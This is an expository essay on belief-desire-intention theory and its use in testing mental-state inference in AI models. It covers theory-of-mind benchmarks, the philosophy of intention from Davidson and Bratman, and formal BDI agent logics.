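# Belief-Desire-Intention Modelling as a Test of Mental-State Inference in Artificial Agents

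## What does it mean to test a machine with beliefs, desires and intentions?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework explains an agent's actions by its beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it wants) and intentions (what it has settled on doing). Philosophers use the framework to account for human action, and engineers use it to design software agents. Since the arrival of language models (AI systems that learn to continue text), researchers have also used it to write tests. The machine gets a story, a dialogue or a filmed scene and must answer questions about what someone in it believes, wants or intends.

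Suppose a woman walks to the shop at half past six. She believes the shop is open, she wants groceries, and she intends to go now rather than tomorrow. If she had thought the shop was closed, she would have stayed at home, however much she wanted groceries. She would also have stayed at home if her fridge had been full, even if she believed the shop was open. And she could have held the same belief and desire but remained on the sofa, undecided, because she had not formed the intention to go. The explanation holds even if the shop in fact shut at six, because she acts on her belief, which can be mistaken.

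The example of the shop and the groceries comes from *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for describing an agent's mental states. In this vocabulary, beliefs motivate desires and support intentions, and intentions fulfil desires. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, a survey of machine tests by Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), defines beliefs as informational states, things people judge to be true. It defines desires as motivational states that need not imply any commitment, and intentions as choices with commitment, which usually go with concrete action towards a goal. A person with a commitment treats the matter as settled unless something gives her reason to reopen it, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on that feature.

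### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

Nobody can see a belief or a desire, so an onlooker who sees a woman with a shopping bag has to infer what she believes and wants. This is mental-state inference, better known as theory of mind. The name goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees can do it. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states are unobservable and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

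Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched half-minute videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that were too high, outside the cage or behind a box. The experimenters froze the last five seconds and offered her two photographs, one showing a solution. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, where the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it. In a later series, she matched a key to an actor in a locked cage and a burning wick to an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

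Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah imputed at least two states to the actor, "intention or purpose" and "knowledge or belief". They also considered a rival explanation, that she merely put herself in the actor's place. But her choices depended on who the actor was. She chose photographs of good outcomes eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, and two times out of eight for a man she showed no affection for. The evidence on belief was weaker. Shown an adult and a four-year-old facing the same six tasks, Sarah chose the correct outcome five times for each, a result Premack and Woodruff called indeterminate. They also counted wanting the banana and trying to reach it as a single "purpose", so the experiment could not have separated desire from intention, two of the three BDI states.

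The belief half of the problem got a solution first. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace it to commentators on the chimpanzee paper, among them the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If the chocolate really is in the basket, an observer can expect a hungry person to look in the basket simply from knowing where the chocolate is. A correct prediction is evidence of an inferred belief only when the belief and the facts come apart. Wimmer and Perner built a task for children on this reasoning in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used a simpler version that became the standard one. It runs as follows:

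1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally could have known. Control questions check that the child has followed the story. Four-year-olds tend to pass and younger children tend to fail.

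Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where Sally will look requires knowing what she wants as well as what she believes, since she will look for the marble only if she wants it. But the story makes her desire obvious, so the child only has to work out her belief. The story doesn't address whether Sally has settled on fetching the marble or would give up the idea if someone offered her something else.

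### Why false beliefs were not enough

Bloom and German made two criticisms of the false-belief task that also apply to machines. The first is that passing it requires abilities unrelated to reasoning about minds. Three-year-olds also fail when asked about an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief, so they may have trouble setting aside the present state of things. The second is that the task misses a great deal of mental-state inference. When two-year-olds ask for a toy on a high shelf, they name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when somebody put it there, which suggests that they keep some track of what the parent knows.

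The worry about language models has been the opposite, that they pass too easily. The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested models on forty newly written false-belief tasks, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then changed small details in such tasks. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but then failed to account for the character in the altered version being able to see the popcorn.

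Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, explain why passing a test does not necessarily demonstrate the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists sometimes test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition in robots or children. A model could similarly pass a false-belief test without inferring beliefs, because the stories follow a template and are common in the psychological literature from which models learn.

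Research has also concentrated on the false-belief task at the expense of other tests. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, reviewed 830 studies of children under six and found that 75.5% measured the understanding of beliefs, 21.4% of desires and 4.3% of intentions. Tests of machines are still narrow too. *CogToM* (2026) describes existing ones as largely restricted to false-belief tasks and the like. It introduces a benchmark with more than 8,000 items of 46 kinds, on which the results of 22 models, including GPT-5.1, vary widely from one kind of item to another.

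The three-state scheme addresses the complaint about narrowness fairly directly. Premack later described the chimpanzee question in these terms. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes him asking whether the ape wonders what another individual really wants, what he believes, and what his intentions are. A tester can ask separately whether the woman thinks the shop is open, what she wants from it, and whether she has decided to go. Separate questions can reveal that a machine gets the belief right but the intention wrong, which a single overall score would hide.

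The scheme also specifies how the states lead to action, which gives the tester a second kind of check. *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work from images and video, arranges its questions in a chain in which the agent perceives a scene, forms beliefs about it (including beliefs about what the people in it believe), derives a desire, commits to an intention and then chooses an action. The tester can check whether the answers fit together. A machine might answer that a woman thinks a shop is shut, that she wants groceries, and that she intends to buy them there right now. Each answer could be true on its own, but together they make no sense without further explanation. The tester can also change only the belief, for example by putting a "closed" sign in the window where she can see it, and check whether the predicted action changes too.

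### Three states or seven

Many machine tests use a longer list instead. Beaudoin and colleagues drew up the Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS) from the 220 measures they found. It divides 39 abilities into seven categories: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what a person can see or hear) and non-literal communication, such as irony and white lies. Ma and colleagues applied the list to AI benchmarks in 2023 to show which mental states the benchmarks neglected. They found that researchers concentrated on belief and intention. Intention had therefore received more attention in tests of machines than in tests of children, although Ma and colleagues counted under intention both tests of what a speaker means to convey and tests of what an agent means to do.

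The best-known test that uses the list is *ToMBench*, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote from scratch to keep its stories out of the models' training data. They dropped percepts, which call for pictures, and kept six categories and 31 abilities. Eight established psychological tasks covered only 19 of those abilities, so they wrote extra questions for the other twelve, for a total of 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. Averaged over the abilities, twenty graduate students scored 86.1% and the best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3%. Those models are now three years old, so the pattern of the scores is more useful than the gap, which is out of date. A high score on belief was a poor guide to the other abilities. One GPT-4 version got 82.8% of the English belief questions right but only 52.1% of the questions about what characters know. It even beat the students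 on the false-belief task, a result that Chen and colleagues attribute to the templated stories.

ATOMS is an inventory of what psychologists had found ways to measure in small children. Its breadth is an advantage because beliefs, desires and intentions alone are awkward for describing a man who slams a door in anger, or who says "lovely weather" in a downpour. Some of its 39 abilities concern a single link, such as the influence of desires on what people do, but it has no general account of how its seven states combine to produce an action. Testing with ATOMS gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The BDI scheme covers less, but a tester can use it to work out which answers ought to go together.

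### Naming, using and having

People discussing these tests often conflate three claims about a machine: that it can name another agent's mental states, that it can use those states to predict what the agent will do, and that it has such states itself.

In most tests, the tester asks the machine to name the mental state behind something a person did or said, then compares its reply with an answer key of accepted labels. Hu and colleagues write people's inference as a mapping f from an observed action A to a mental state M, and the machine's as a mapping f′ from A to M′. Giving the same answer as people (M′ = M) doesn't show that the machine reached it by the same computation (f′ = f), much as a lookup table can give correct products without multiplying.

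Using mental states means reasoning in the opposite direction, from the states to the action. The tester says what the woman believes, wants and intends, and asks where she will be at seven o'clock. Some researchers think the important distinction is between predicting another agent's states or behaviour and adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls "functional" theory of mind. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a model may understand the principles, which ToMBench tests, without dealing effectively with people.

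Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested that further step with a game in which two copies of a model, each with a different profession, must pick the same word from four without communicating. In one version, only the first player knows the other's profession, and both players know about this imbalance. Both should choose the word that suits the second player's profession, because the second player doesn't know the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one frontier model among the fourteen tested, did this nearly every time, while the others mostly succeeded in 20 to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on what its partner knew.

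A model may also do well at a task that calls for using an inference about another agent, yet do badly when asked to state that inference. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The employer, an algorithm that adapts to the player, chooses whether to inspect. Asking a model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own raised the earnings of all three models that tried it. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, predicted the employer's moves with below-chance accuracy. Across the models and the human players, those who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. A player can therefore score better in such a game without reading the opponent better. GPT-5 gives stronger evidence of mental-state inference.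 It did about as well as people in this game and better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted the depth of its reasoning to opponents of different sophistication.

Having beliefs and desires is also different from attributing them to others, and the phrase "has a theory of mind" makes the two easy to confuse. Premack and Woodruff used the phrase for what an individual attributes to others. Sarah got yogurt or fruit at the end of a session, and nobody needed an experiment to show that she wanted it; the experiment tested whether she could tell what the man in the cage wanted. A language model will readily answer questions about what Sally wants and where she thinks the marble is, but whether the model itself wants or believes anything is disputed. An agent whose designers gave it an explicit store of beliefs about shops and opening hours has beliefs in the engineer's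 sense, but it may have no way to represent what the woman with the bag believes.

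## What makes an intention more than a belief and a desire?

The woman who walks to the shop at half past six believes that it is open and wants groceries. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that such a pair of states is enough to explain an intentional action. If he was right, a tester who knows what she believes and wants has nothing more to learn about her intention. Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intention is a separate state with its own function, and the BDI framework follows him on this point.

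### Belief, desire and the right connection

In Davidson's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains it, a person acts intentionally when her action is related in the right way to a "primary reason", which consists of a pro-attitude towards actions with some feature and a belief that this action has that feature. Pro-attitudes include wanting, valuing and other ways of being in favour of something. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Pro-Attitude*, traces the term to British philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s, who were trying to interpret the word "good", and notes that Davidson's article brought it into the philosophy of action.

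The woman favours actions that get her groceries, and she believes that walking to the shop is one. Saying she is walking there "with the intention of buying groceries" redescribes her walk in terms of that desire and belief, without naming a third mental state. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), nicknamed this account a "glue theory" of intention because it adds only the connection between the belief and desire and the action.

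The account has trouble with intentions that come before any action. A man may intend to write a book review before he has opened the book, so there is no action yet to redescribe. In 1978 Davidson accepted that such "pure intending" exists and that, once we admit this, we have no reason to deny that the same state is present when the person acts. He now identified intending with an all-out judgement that an action is desirable, and added that nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible. The woman may think that the rain counts against going out and the empty fridge counts in favour, but neither thought is an intention. On the revised view, she intends to go when she judges without qualification that going is desirable.

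Bratman's main objection concerned ties. Suppose a traveller knows that two routes home are equally good. If an all-out judgement ranks an action above every alternative, she can't intend to take either route, although people settle such ties every day. If it ranks the action only no lower than the alternatives, she can intend to take both, although she knows she can take only one. Weakness of will raises a related difficulty, because a smoker can conclude that he ought to quit and then decide to keep smoking, which looks like a decision against his own all-out judgement. Davidson replied that the smoker's conclusion is relative to the considerations he has in view, and that his unqualified judgement still favours smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few have found this reply convincing.

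### Plans for a Sunday

Davidson started from intentional action and only later considered intentions for the future. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, reversed this order. He asked why people form intentions for the future when they could decide on the spot. One reason is that deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they need to act. The other is that intentions help people coordinate with others and with their own later selves. For example, a man's wife can meet him at the airport only if he has settled which flight he is taking.

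The theory reached its full form in Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Intentions are pro-attitudes, as desires are, but they have three further features, which Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, sets out with quotations from the book:

- Intentions control conduct. If an intention lasts until the time for action and nothing interferes, the person acts on it. A desire is only one influence on what she does.
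- Intentions resist reconsideration. She treats the question as settled, although new information or a change in what she wants may lead her to reopen it.
- Intentions feed further reasoning. Having decided to go, she starts to work out how.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, later gave a formal analysis of these roles for artificial agents.

Bratman uses an example to illustrate how the roles fit together. He is staying at a hotel on a Sunday and intends to fly home to San Francisco that evening. He hasn't decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport, and he doesn't need to yet. In his terms, the plan is partial. It is also hierarchical, because getting to the airport will be a means to taking the flight.

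At some point he has to fill the gap in his plan. Bratman calls this demand means-end coherence. A plan must include whatever steps the planner believes it now requires. If he intends to catch the flight, believes he must arrange transport now and arranges none, his plan is incoherent, however much he wants to get home. So his intention to fly gives him a problem to solve and determines which options are relevant.

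An afternoon limousine would solve the problem, but he is also planning to meet an old friend in the afternoon. His plans should be consistent, meaning that he could carry them all out together in a world where his beliefs are true. Taking the limousine would make that impossible, so he rules it out without weighing its comfort against the pleasure of seeing his friend. Bratman calls this role of prior intentions a filter of admissibility.

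Taking a cab after the meeting and taking a bus after it both pass the filter. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost, as in the belief-desire account, but only among the options his earlier decisions have left open. Suppose he decides to take a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he tries to get one without asking again whether he wants to go home.

Desires don't have to be consistent with one another. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing he can't do both. But he would be making a mistake if he intended to do both.

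Bratman differs most clearly from Davidson in holding that intentions resist reconsideration. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs, and saw no general reason to stick to it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman's counterexample is a man who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. If he were choosing again, he might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and he may have arranged other things around the theatre. If the trouble of reconsidering outweighs what he would gain by switching, it is reasonable for him to go in. Two people with the same tastes and the same beliefs about the two events could therefore reasonably act differently, because only one of them had already decided on the theatre.

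Someone who intends to see a play has to reconsider if he learns that he can't get in, but not if he hears that the play is even better than he thought. In less clear cases, people mostly rely on habit, because deliberating about whether to deliberate would be unmanageable. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve a person's rational desires in the long run. If the habit is reasonable, so is sticking to the intention in the particular case.

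Bratman denies that having decided on something is itself one more reason to do it, because a foolish decision could then tip the balance in favour of a foolish act. But if plans add no such reasons, why should someone respect the demands on plans when violating those demands would do no harm? The philosophers Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have called such demands a myth, arguing that only the reasons for and against the actions themselves count. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) conceded that the usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why the demands hold in each case, and added that they track the conditions under which a person governs herself. An observer trying to predict someone's behaviour doesn't need to settle why inconsistent plans are irrational, and can rely on the weaker assumption that people who notice a clash between their plans usually revise them.

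Makowski's criticism matters more to an observer. He argues that Bratman concentrates on whether people reconsider their intentions and neglects cases where they abandon them without reconsidering, as they often do in unstable surroundings. If he is right, dropping a plan quickly is weak evidence that someone never intended to carry it out.

### Doing something intentionally and intending to do it

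People speak of intention both as a feature of what someone is doing now and as a state of mind directed at what they will do later. A woman may start her car intentionally, and she may intend on Monday to start it on Tuesday. Bratman calls these the two faces of intention. He argues against the Simple View, an obvious way to connect them, which holds that whoever does something intentionally intends to do that very thing. His argument uses three versions of a video game.

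In the first version, a player guides a missile towards a target. She is skilled, but the game is hard and she doubts that she will succeed. She hits the target, in the way she was trying to. In the second version, she plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. In the third version, the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. If both are about to be hit, the machines shut down. The player knows this, but there is a reward for hitting either target, and she reckons that trying for both gives her the best chance. Again she hits target 1. The argument runs as follows:

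1. She hits target 1 intentionally. She wanted to hit it, she aimed at it, and she succeeded through skill in the way she was trying to.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. She tried just as hard for target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts. So if she intended to hit target 1, she also intended to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she can't hit both, so anyone with both intentions would be irrational.
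5. She is not irrational. Trying for each target is a sensible way to play.
6. So she doesn't have both intentions. Since her attitude to the two targets is the same, she has neither, and the Simple View is false.

The player must still intend something, perhaps to try for each target, or to hit one of the two. Bratman concludes that to do something intentionally, a person must intend to do something, but not necessarily the thing she does. He introduces the term "motivational potential" for the range of things a person could do intentionally in carrying out an intention. Hitting target 1 is in that range, although the player doesn't intend it.

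A defender of the Simple View could reject the first premise and say that the only thing the player does intentionally is hit one of the two targets. Bratman answers that this would fit someone who fired a single shot at a pair of targets without caring which one it struck. But the player tracks each target separately, and she stops trying for target 1 because she sees that she has hit it.

The fourth premise is easier to resist. Hugh McCann proposed in 1991 that the pressure to keep one's intentions consistent is real but can be outweighed, as when it makes sense to pursue two incompatible goals in the hope of achieving one. On his view, the player intends to hit each target and is reasonable to do so. McCann also objected that Bratman needs too many states that resemble intentions without being intentions. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* also contends that the argument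 fails, but suggests that the Simple View is probably false for other reasons.

Bratman also uses side effects to separate what people do intentionally from what they intend. Suppose a runner intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom. He is aware of the damage as he runs. Bratman thinks we would say that he wears them down intentionally, even though he doesn't intend to. If he did intend to, he would be disposed to look for ways of wearing them down and would probably check their condition as he ran, but he does neither. By contrast, his intention to be at the track by nine leads him to think about how to get there and guides him on the way.

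We would call the damage intentional even though the runner never intended it. Bratman explains that we use the word "intentional" partly to hold people responsible, and a runner who knowingly ruins an heirloom can't escape blame by saying that he didn't want to. When we ask what he intends, we are trying to explain and predict his behaviour. Someone can therefore do something on purpose without intending to do it.

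The 1987 book makes the point with two bomber pilots, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints. Both want to help win the war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children inside and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. He knows that the school next door will be destroyed too and the children killed. He has worried about this a great deal and has decided that the military gain outweighs it. With the tests from the marathon case filled in, the argument is:

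1. Both pilots are sure that their bombs will kill the children.
2. Terror Bomber's plan needs the deaths. He has to work out how to bring them about, and he will direct his mission accordingly.
3. Strategic Bomber's plan doesn't need them. He looks for no way of causing them, and if the school turned out to be empty he would carry on as before.
4. A person intends a result only if it has the role of an intention in her reasoning and conduct.
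5. So Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, while Strategic Bomber only expects to.

The case is a strong argument against the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's proposal to equate what a person intends with what she foresees when assigning responsibility. It is a weaker argument against reducing intention to belief and desire, because a reductionist can explain the difference between the bombers by their desires. Terror Bomber wants the deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber doesn't want them at all.

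Moral philosophers use the two pilots to discuss the doctrine of double effect, according to which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Bratman says his own interest is in the psychology. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the example leaves too much open, including the pilots' states of mind and how their situations differ. He is criticizing the moral doctrine, but his objection also applies to test questions based on such stories. Unless the story specifies what each pilot would do if the school were empty, readers have to supply the evidence for his intention themselves.

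Bratman connects both faces of intention to a single state. Other philosophers posit two kinds of intention, one for the future and one for the present. Brozzo (2021) rejects that division in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*. A more basic doubt is whether plans have enough to do with ordinary action to unify the two faces. Bratman himself gives the example of someone who reaches up to catch a ball that a friend has unexpectedly thrown. She catches it intentionally, but it is unclear that she has formed any intention. Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, rejects the view that intention is a plan-like mental state, which he describes as overwhelmingly predominant. He proposes that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing in an attempt to do it, and that the two cases have no state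 of intention in common. If he is right, asking what a person intends by her action is not asking about a hidden state behind it.

### How people tell a desire from an intention

The philosophers were trying to establish what intentions are, while Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, asked how ordinary people decide that someone has an intention and not just a desire. This bears directly on tests of machines, because the answer key usually depends on people's judgements. Malle and Knobe proposed three criteria.

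Intentions differ from desires first in their content. A person can want anything, including world peace or a victory for her favourite athlete, but she can intend only to do something herself. To check this, Malle and Knobe took between 30 and 100 uses of each of six verbs from a database of news text. What people intended, planned or decided concerned the person herself in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what they wanted, wished or hoped. Two coders, who couldn't see which verb the writer had used, also rated how much control the person had over what she wanted or intended, on a scale from −2 to +2. Average ratings ranged from −0.28 for "wish" to 0.24 for "want" among the desire verbs, and from 0.94 for "plan" to 1.46 for "decide" among the intention verbs.

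The other criteria are function in reasoning and commitment. A person's deliberation tends to start with desires, and it ends with an intention. Commitment means that she has made up her mind. Nobody can see this directly, so Malle and Knobe suggest that people look for signs of it, such as investing early (for example, by buying a ticket), turning down alternatives, or putting her credibility at stake by announcing her plan.

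In a test of all three criteria, students read sentences with a missing verb and chose the best verb from a list of five or six. One sample had 109 students and another had 206. The table gives some of the results.

| Criterion | What the sentence described | Students choosing an intention verb |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The speaker being back by midnight | 82% |
| Content | The person spoken to being back by midnight | 6% |
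| Function in reasoning | Carl making a large donation, as a result of wanting to seem generous | 97% |
| Function in reasoning | Carl making a large donation, but knowing little about charities | 43% |
| Commitment | A woman moving to Europe, having already given notice | 84% |
| Commitment | A woman moving to Europe next year | 41% |
| Commitment | A woman moving to Europe some day, her childhood dream | 15% |

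Malle and Knobe conclude that people classify a state as an intention only if it meets all three criteria. The evidence for the reasoning criterion is the weakest. Of the 183 desire verbs in the news sample, only 15 came with an explicit sign of their place in someone's reasoning, and nine of those marked a starting point. The pattern was clearer for intention verbs, with 38 of 42 marking a conclusion. The sentences about Europe show a strong gradient, but they vary both the time of the move and the woman's commitment to it. Choosing the right English verb for a sentence is easier than working out from someone's behaviour whether they have made up their mind.

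The results fit the planning theory well. Bratman stresses that an intention, once formed, feeds into further reasoning, while Malle and Knobe found that people recognise an intention as the product of reasoning, but the two are compatible. A person who wants chocolate might form an intention to go to the corner shop, which then leads her to wonder where she left her keys.

Malle and Knobe suggest that people need both concepts because intentions are more useful for predicting actions and desires for explaining them. A woman's intentions are the best guide to what she will do this evening, but once she has acted, learning that she intended to do so explains very little. Her desires explain more, and they also apply to other occasions. Malle and Knobe didn't test this, but it implies that people who ask why someone acted are more likely to hear about a desire than an intention.

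### Reductionists and cognitivists

Some philosophers still think that an intention consists only of beliefs and desires. Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that to intend an action is to believe that one will do it and to have a suitable desire that guides one towards doing it. Michael Ridge and Neil Sinhababu have since defended other reductions. This view is economical, and it easily explains how an intention can make an action rational. Mintoff notes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that on Audi's account, someone who intends to mow a lawn wants to mow it more than she wants to do anything else. Since desires are commonly thought to provide reasons, she then has a very good reason to mow it. But Mintoff considers whether the reduction succeeds a large and open question.

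Bratman replies that even the strongest desire is not a commitment. The woman on the sofa may want to go to the shop more than anything else, and may even expect to go, without having settled on going. Until she decides, she has no reason to look for her shopping bag or turn down a friend who wants to visit. A reductionist could answer that being settled consists of further beliefs and desires, such as a wish not to waste more time on the question. Bratman admitted in 1984 that his case against the belief-desire model was indirect. It rests on how much the planning theory explains by treating intention as a distinct state, so a reduction that explained the same patterns would weaken it.

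Wayne Davis found a different fault in Audi's version, which allows the belief and the desire to be unrelated. He therefore required the person to believe that she will act because she wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the belief then contributes nothing, since it only reflects what the desire is already bringing about.

Cognitivists hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and that this belief accounts for at least some of the demands on intentions. Ordinary speech supports this view. People announce their intentions by saying "I am going to", as if making a prediction, and Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say that one intends to do something but might not do it. Cognitivism also offers a simple explanation of why intentions should be consistent. Each intention involves a belief, and beliefs should be consistent. Cognitivism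 treats means-end coherence similarly. A man who believes that he will catch a flight, and that he can catch it only by taking a cab, ought to believe that he will take a cab.

Bratman replies that a person could meet that last demand just by predicting that he will take a cab, without intending to take one, whereas a coherent planner has to form the intention. He also objects to David Velleman's 1989 account, which described intentions as expectations that fulfil themselves because the person wants them to come true. If people generally tend to do what they expect of themselves, Bratman argues, they should be just as motivated to trip over a step when they expect to trip. Strategic Bomber is also a problem for cognitivists. He finishes deliberating fully believing that he will kill the children, so cognitivists need something besides that belief to explain why he doesn't intend to.

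The most direct reply is a counterexample. A man plans to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will forget nor that he will remember. Bratman thinks the man still intends to stop, because that is his plan.

A cognitivist might require only that the man think he is more likely than not to stop. Bratman argues that this would prevent intentions from combining into plans. Suppose someone is 60% confident that she will go to the bank today and 60% confident that she will go to the post office, and that the two events are independent. She is only 36% confident that she will do both, so by this standard she could intend to do each errand but not to do both. Gilbert Harman and Velleman say instead that a person in such doubt intends only to try. But the forgetful cyclist may not even remember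 to try. Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise have been. That is probably true of the cyclist, and it is consistent with Bratman's description of him.

Strict cognitivists therefore deny that the cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore, while Bratman holds that he does. A tester who writes a story about a forgetful character with a plan has to choose between these views before she can mark any answer as correct.

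## How did the theory become a model of an agent, and what does that give a tester?

A story can leave unclear whether a forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore. A programmer who builds a BDI agent has to settle such questions, because the program must record what the agent has decided to do and include a rule for deleting that record. A tester can then compare an observer's guess about the agent's intentions with what the program has stored.

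Bratman's 1987 book is a theory of human planning, and several people took part in the move from theory to software. Bratman worked out a design for artificial agents with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in logic. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff wrote a different logic and a program loop to go with it. Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already built the Procedural Reasoning System, which *Planning Agents* names as the first working BDI architecture, and had published on it in 1986. Bratman's book often gets the credit for BDI agents. For example, the developers of Jadex, a toolkit for programming them, write that Bratman introduced the architecture as a philosophical model and that Rao and Georgeff turned it into a formal theory and an execution model.

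Bratman led a working group on rational agency at Stanford in 1985–86, according to his university profile, *Michael Bratman*. He and his co-authors later thanked Cohen, Georgeff and Lansky as fellow members of the project.

### Reasoning while the world changes

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that reasoning takes time, during which the world may change. Decision theorists took an agent's options as given and asked how to weigh them. AI researchers wrote programs that searched for a series of actions leading to a goal, and usually assumed that nothing else would change in the meantime. A robot has to find options as well as weigh them, and it doesn't have time to start again at every moment.

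In this design, the agent's existing plans limit how much reasoning it does. One component proposes ways to fill gaps in those plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A separate component, based on Bratman's filter of admissibility, blocks options that are incompatible with the plans before the agent deliberates. The filter has to use less computation than it saves, so the designers may have to accept one that sometimes blocks a compatible option or lets through an incompatible one.

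An agent that never considered a blocked option would be stubborn, so Bratman and colleagues added an override, a set of conditions under which the agent does consider one and reopens its plan. They illustrate it with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display, assumes the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one.

- On arrival, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering pays, since turning a knob is far cheaper than replacing a tube.
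- Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable. Repair turns out to be slightly better, but working this out takes more time than the improvement is worth.
- Rosie finds a spare tube on the site that is slightly better than the one it brought. If comparing the two would hold up important jobs, it does well to fit its own tube without deliberating.

No override is right in every case. If the designers make Rosie quicker to reconsider, it will waste more time on fruitless deliberation, and if they make it slower, it will miss more opportunities.

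The third case matters most to an observer because someone who knew only Rosie's beliefs and preferences would predict the wrong action. Rosie knows about the better tube and would choose it after deliberating, but fits the worse one.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1987), in *Intention = Choice + Commitment*, published a first version of their theory in the same year as Bratman's book. The full version came out in 1990, in Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*. They build intention out of belief and goal. BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that p is true in all the futures that x has chosen to pursue. A goal is persistent if the agent can drop it only on certain grounds:

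P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

In words, x has the goal that p will be true later and believes that p is false now. Before x drops the goal, x must come to believe either that p is true or that it never will be (□¬p). The definition of intending an action a follows:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "and then". So x intends to do a if x has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The belief clause excludes accidents, so a robot that knocks a parcel off its tray at the right door hasn't carried out an intention to deliver it.

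Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatically committed if it gives up a goal only on these two grounds. They also define a weaker, relativised commitment, which the agent may drop when it stops believing some further condition. For a delivery, the condition might be that somebody still wants the parcel.

Their definition of intention uses only beliefs, goals and their order in time, although Bratman thought that states of these kinds were insufficient for intention.

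### Three operators

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention an operator of its own, alongside those for belief and goal. They define all three by sets of possible worlds, each of which is a tree with a single past and many branching futures:

- BEL(φ): φ is true in every world the agent considers possible.
- GOAL(φ): φ is true in every world the agent wants to be in.
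- INTEND(φ): φ is true in every world the agent has committed itself to trying to realise.

Each world the agent considers possible must have a corresponding goal world made up of some of that world's branches, and each goal world must have an intention world made up of some of the goal world's branches. As a result, the agent can adopt a goal only if it believes there is some way to reach it, and can intend a course of action only if that course is among its goals.

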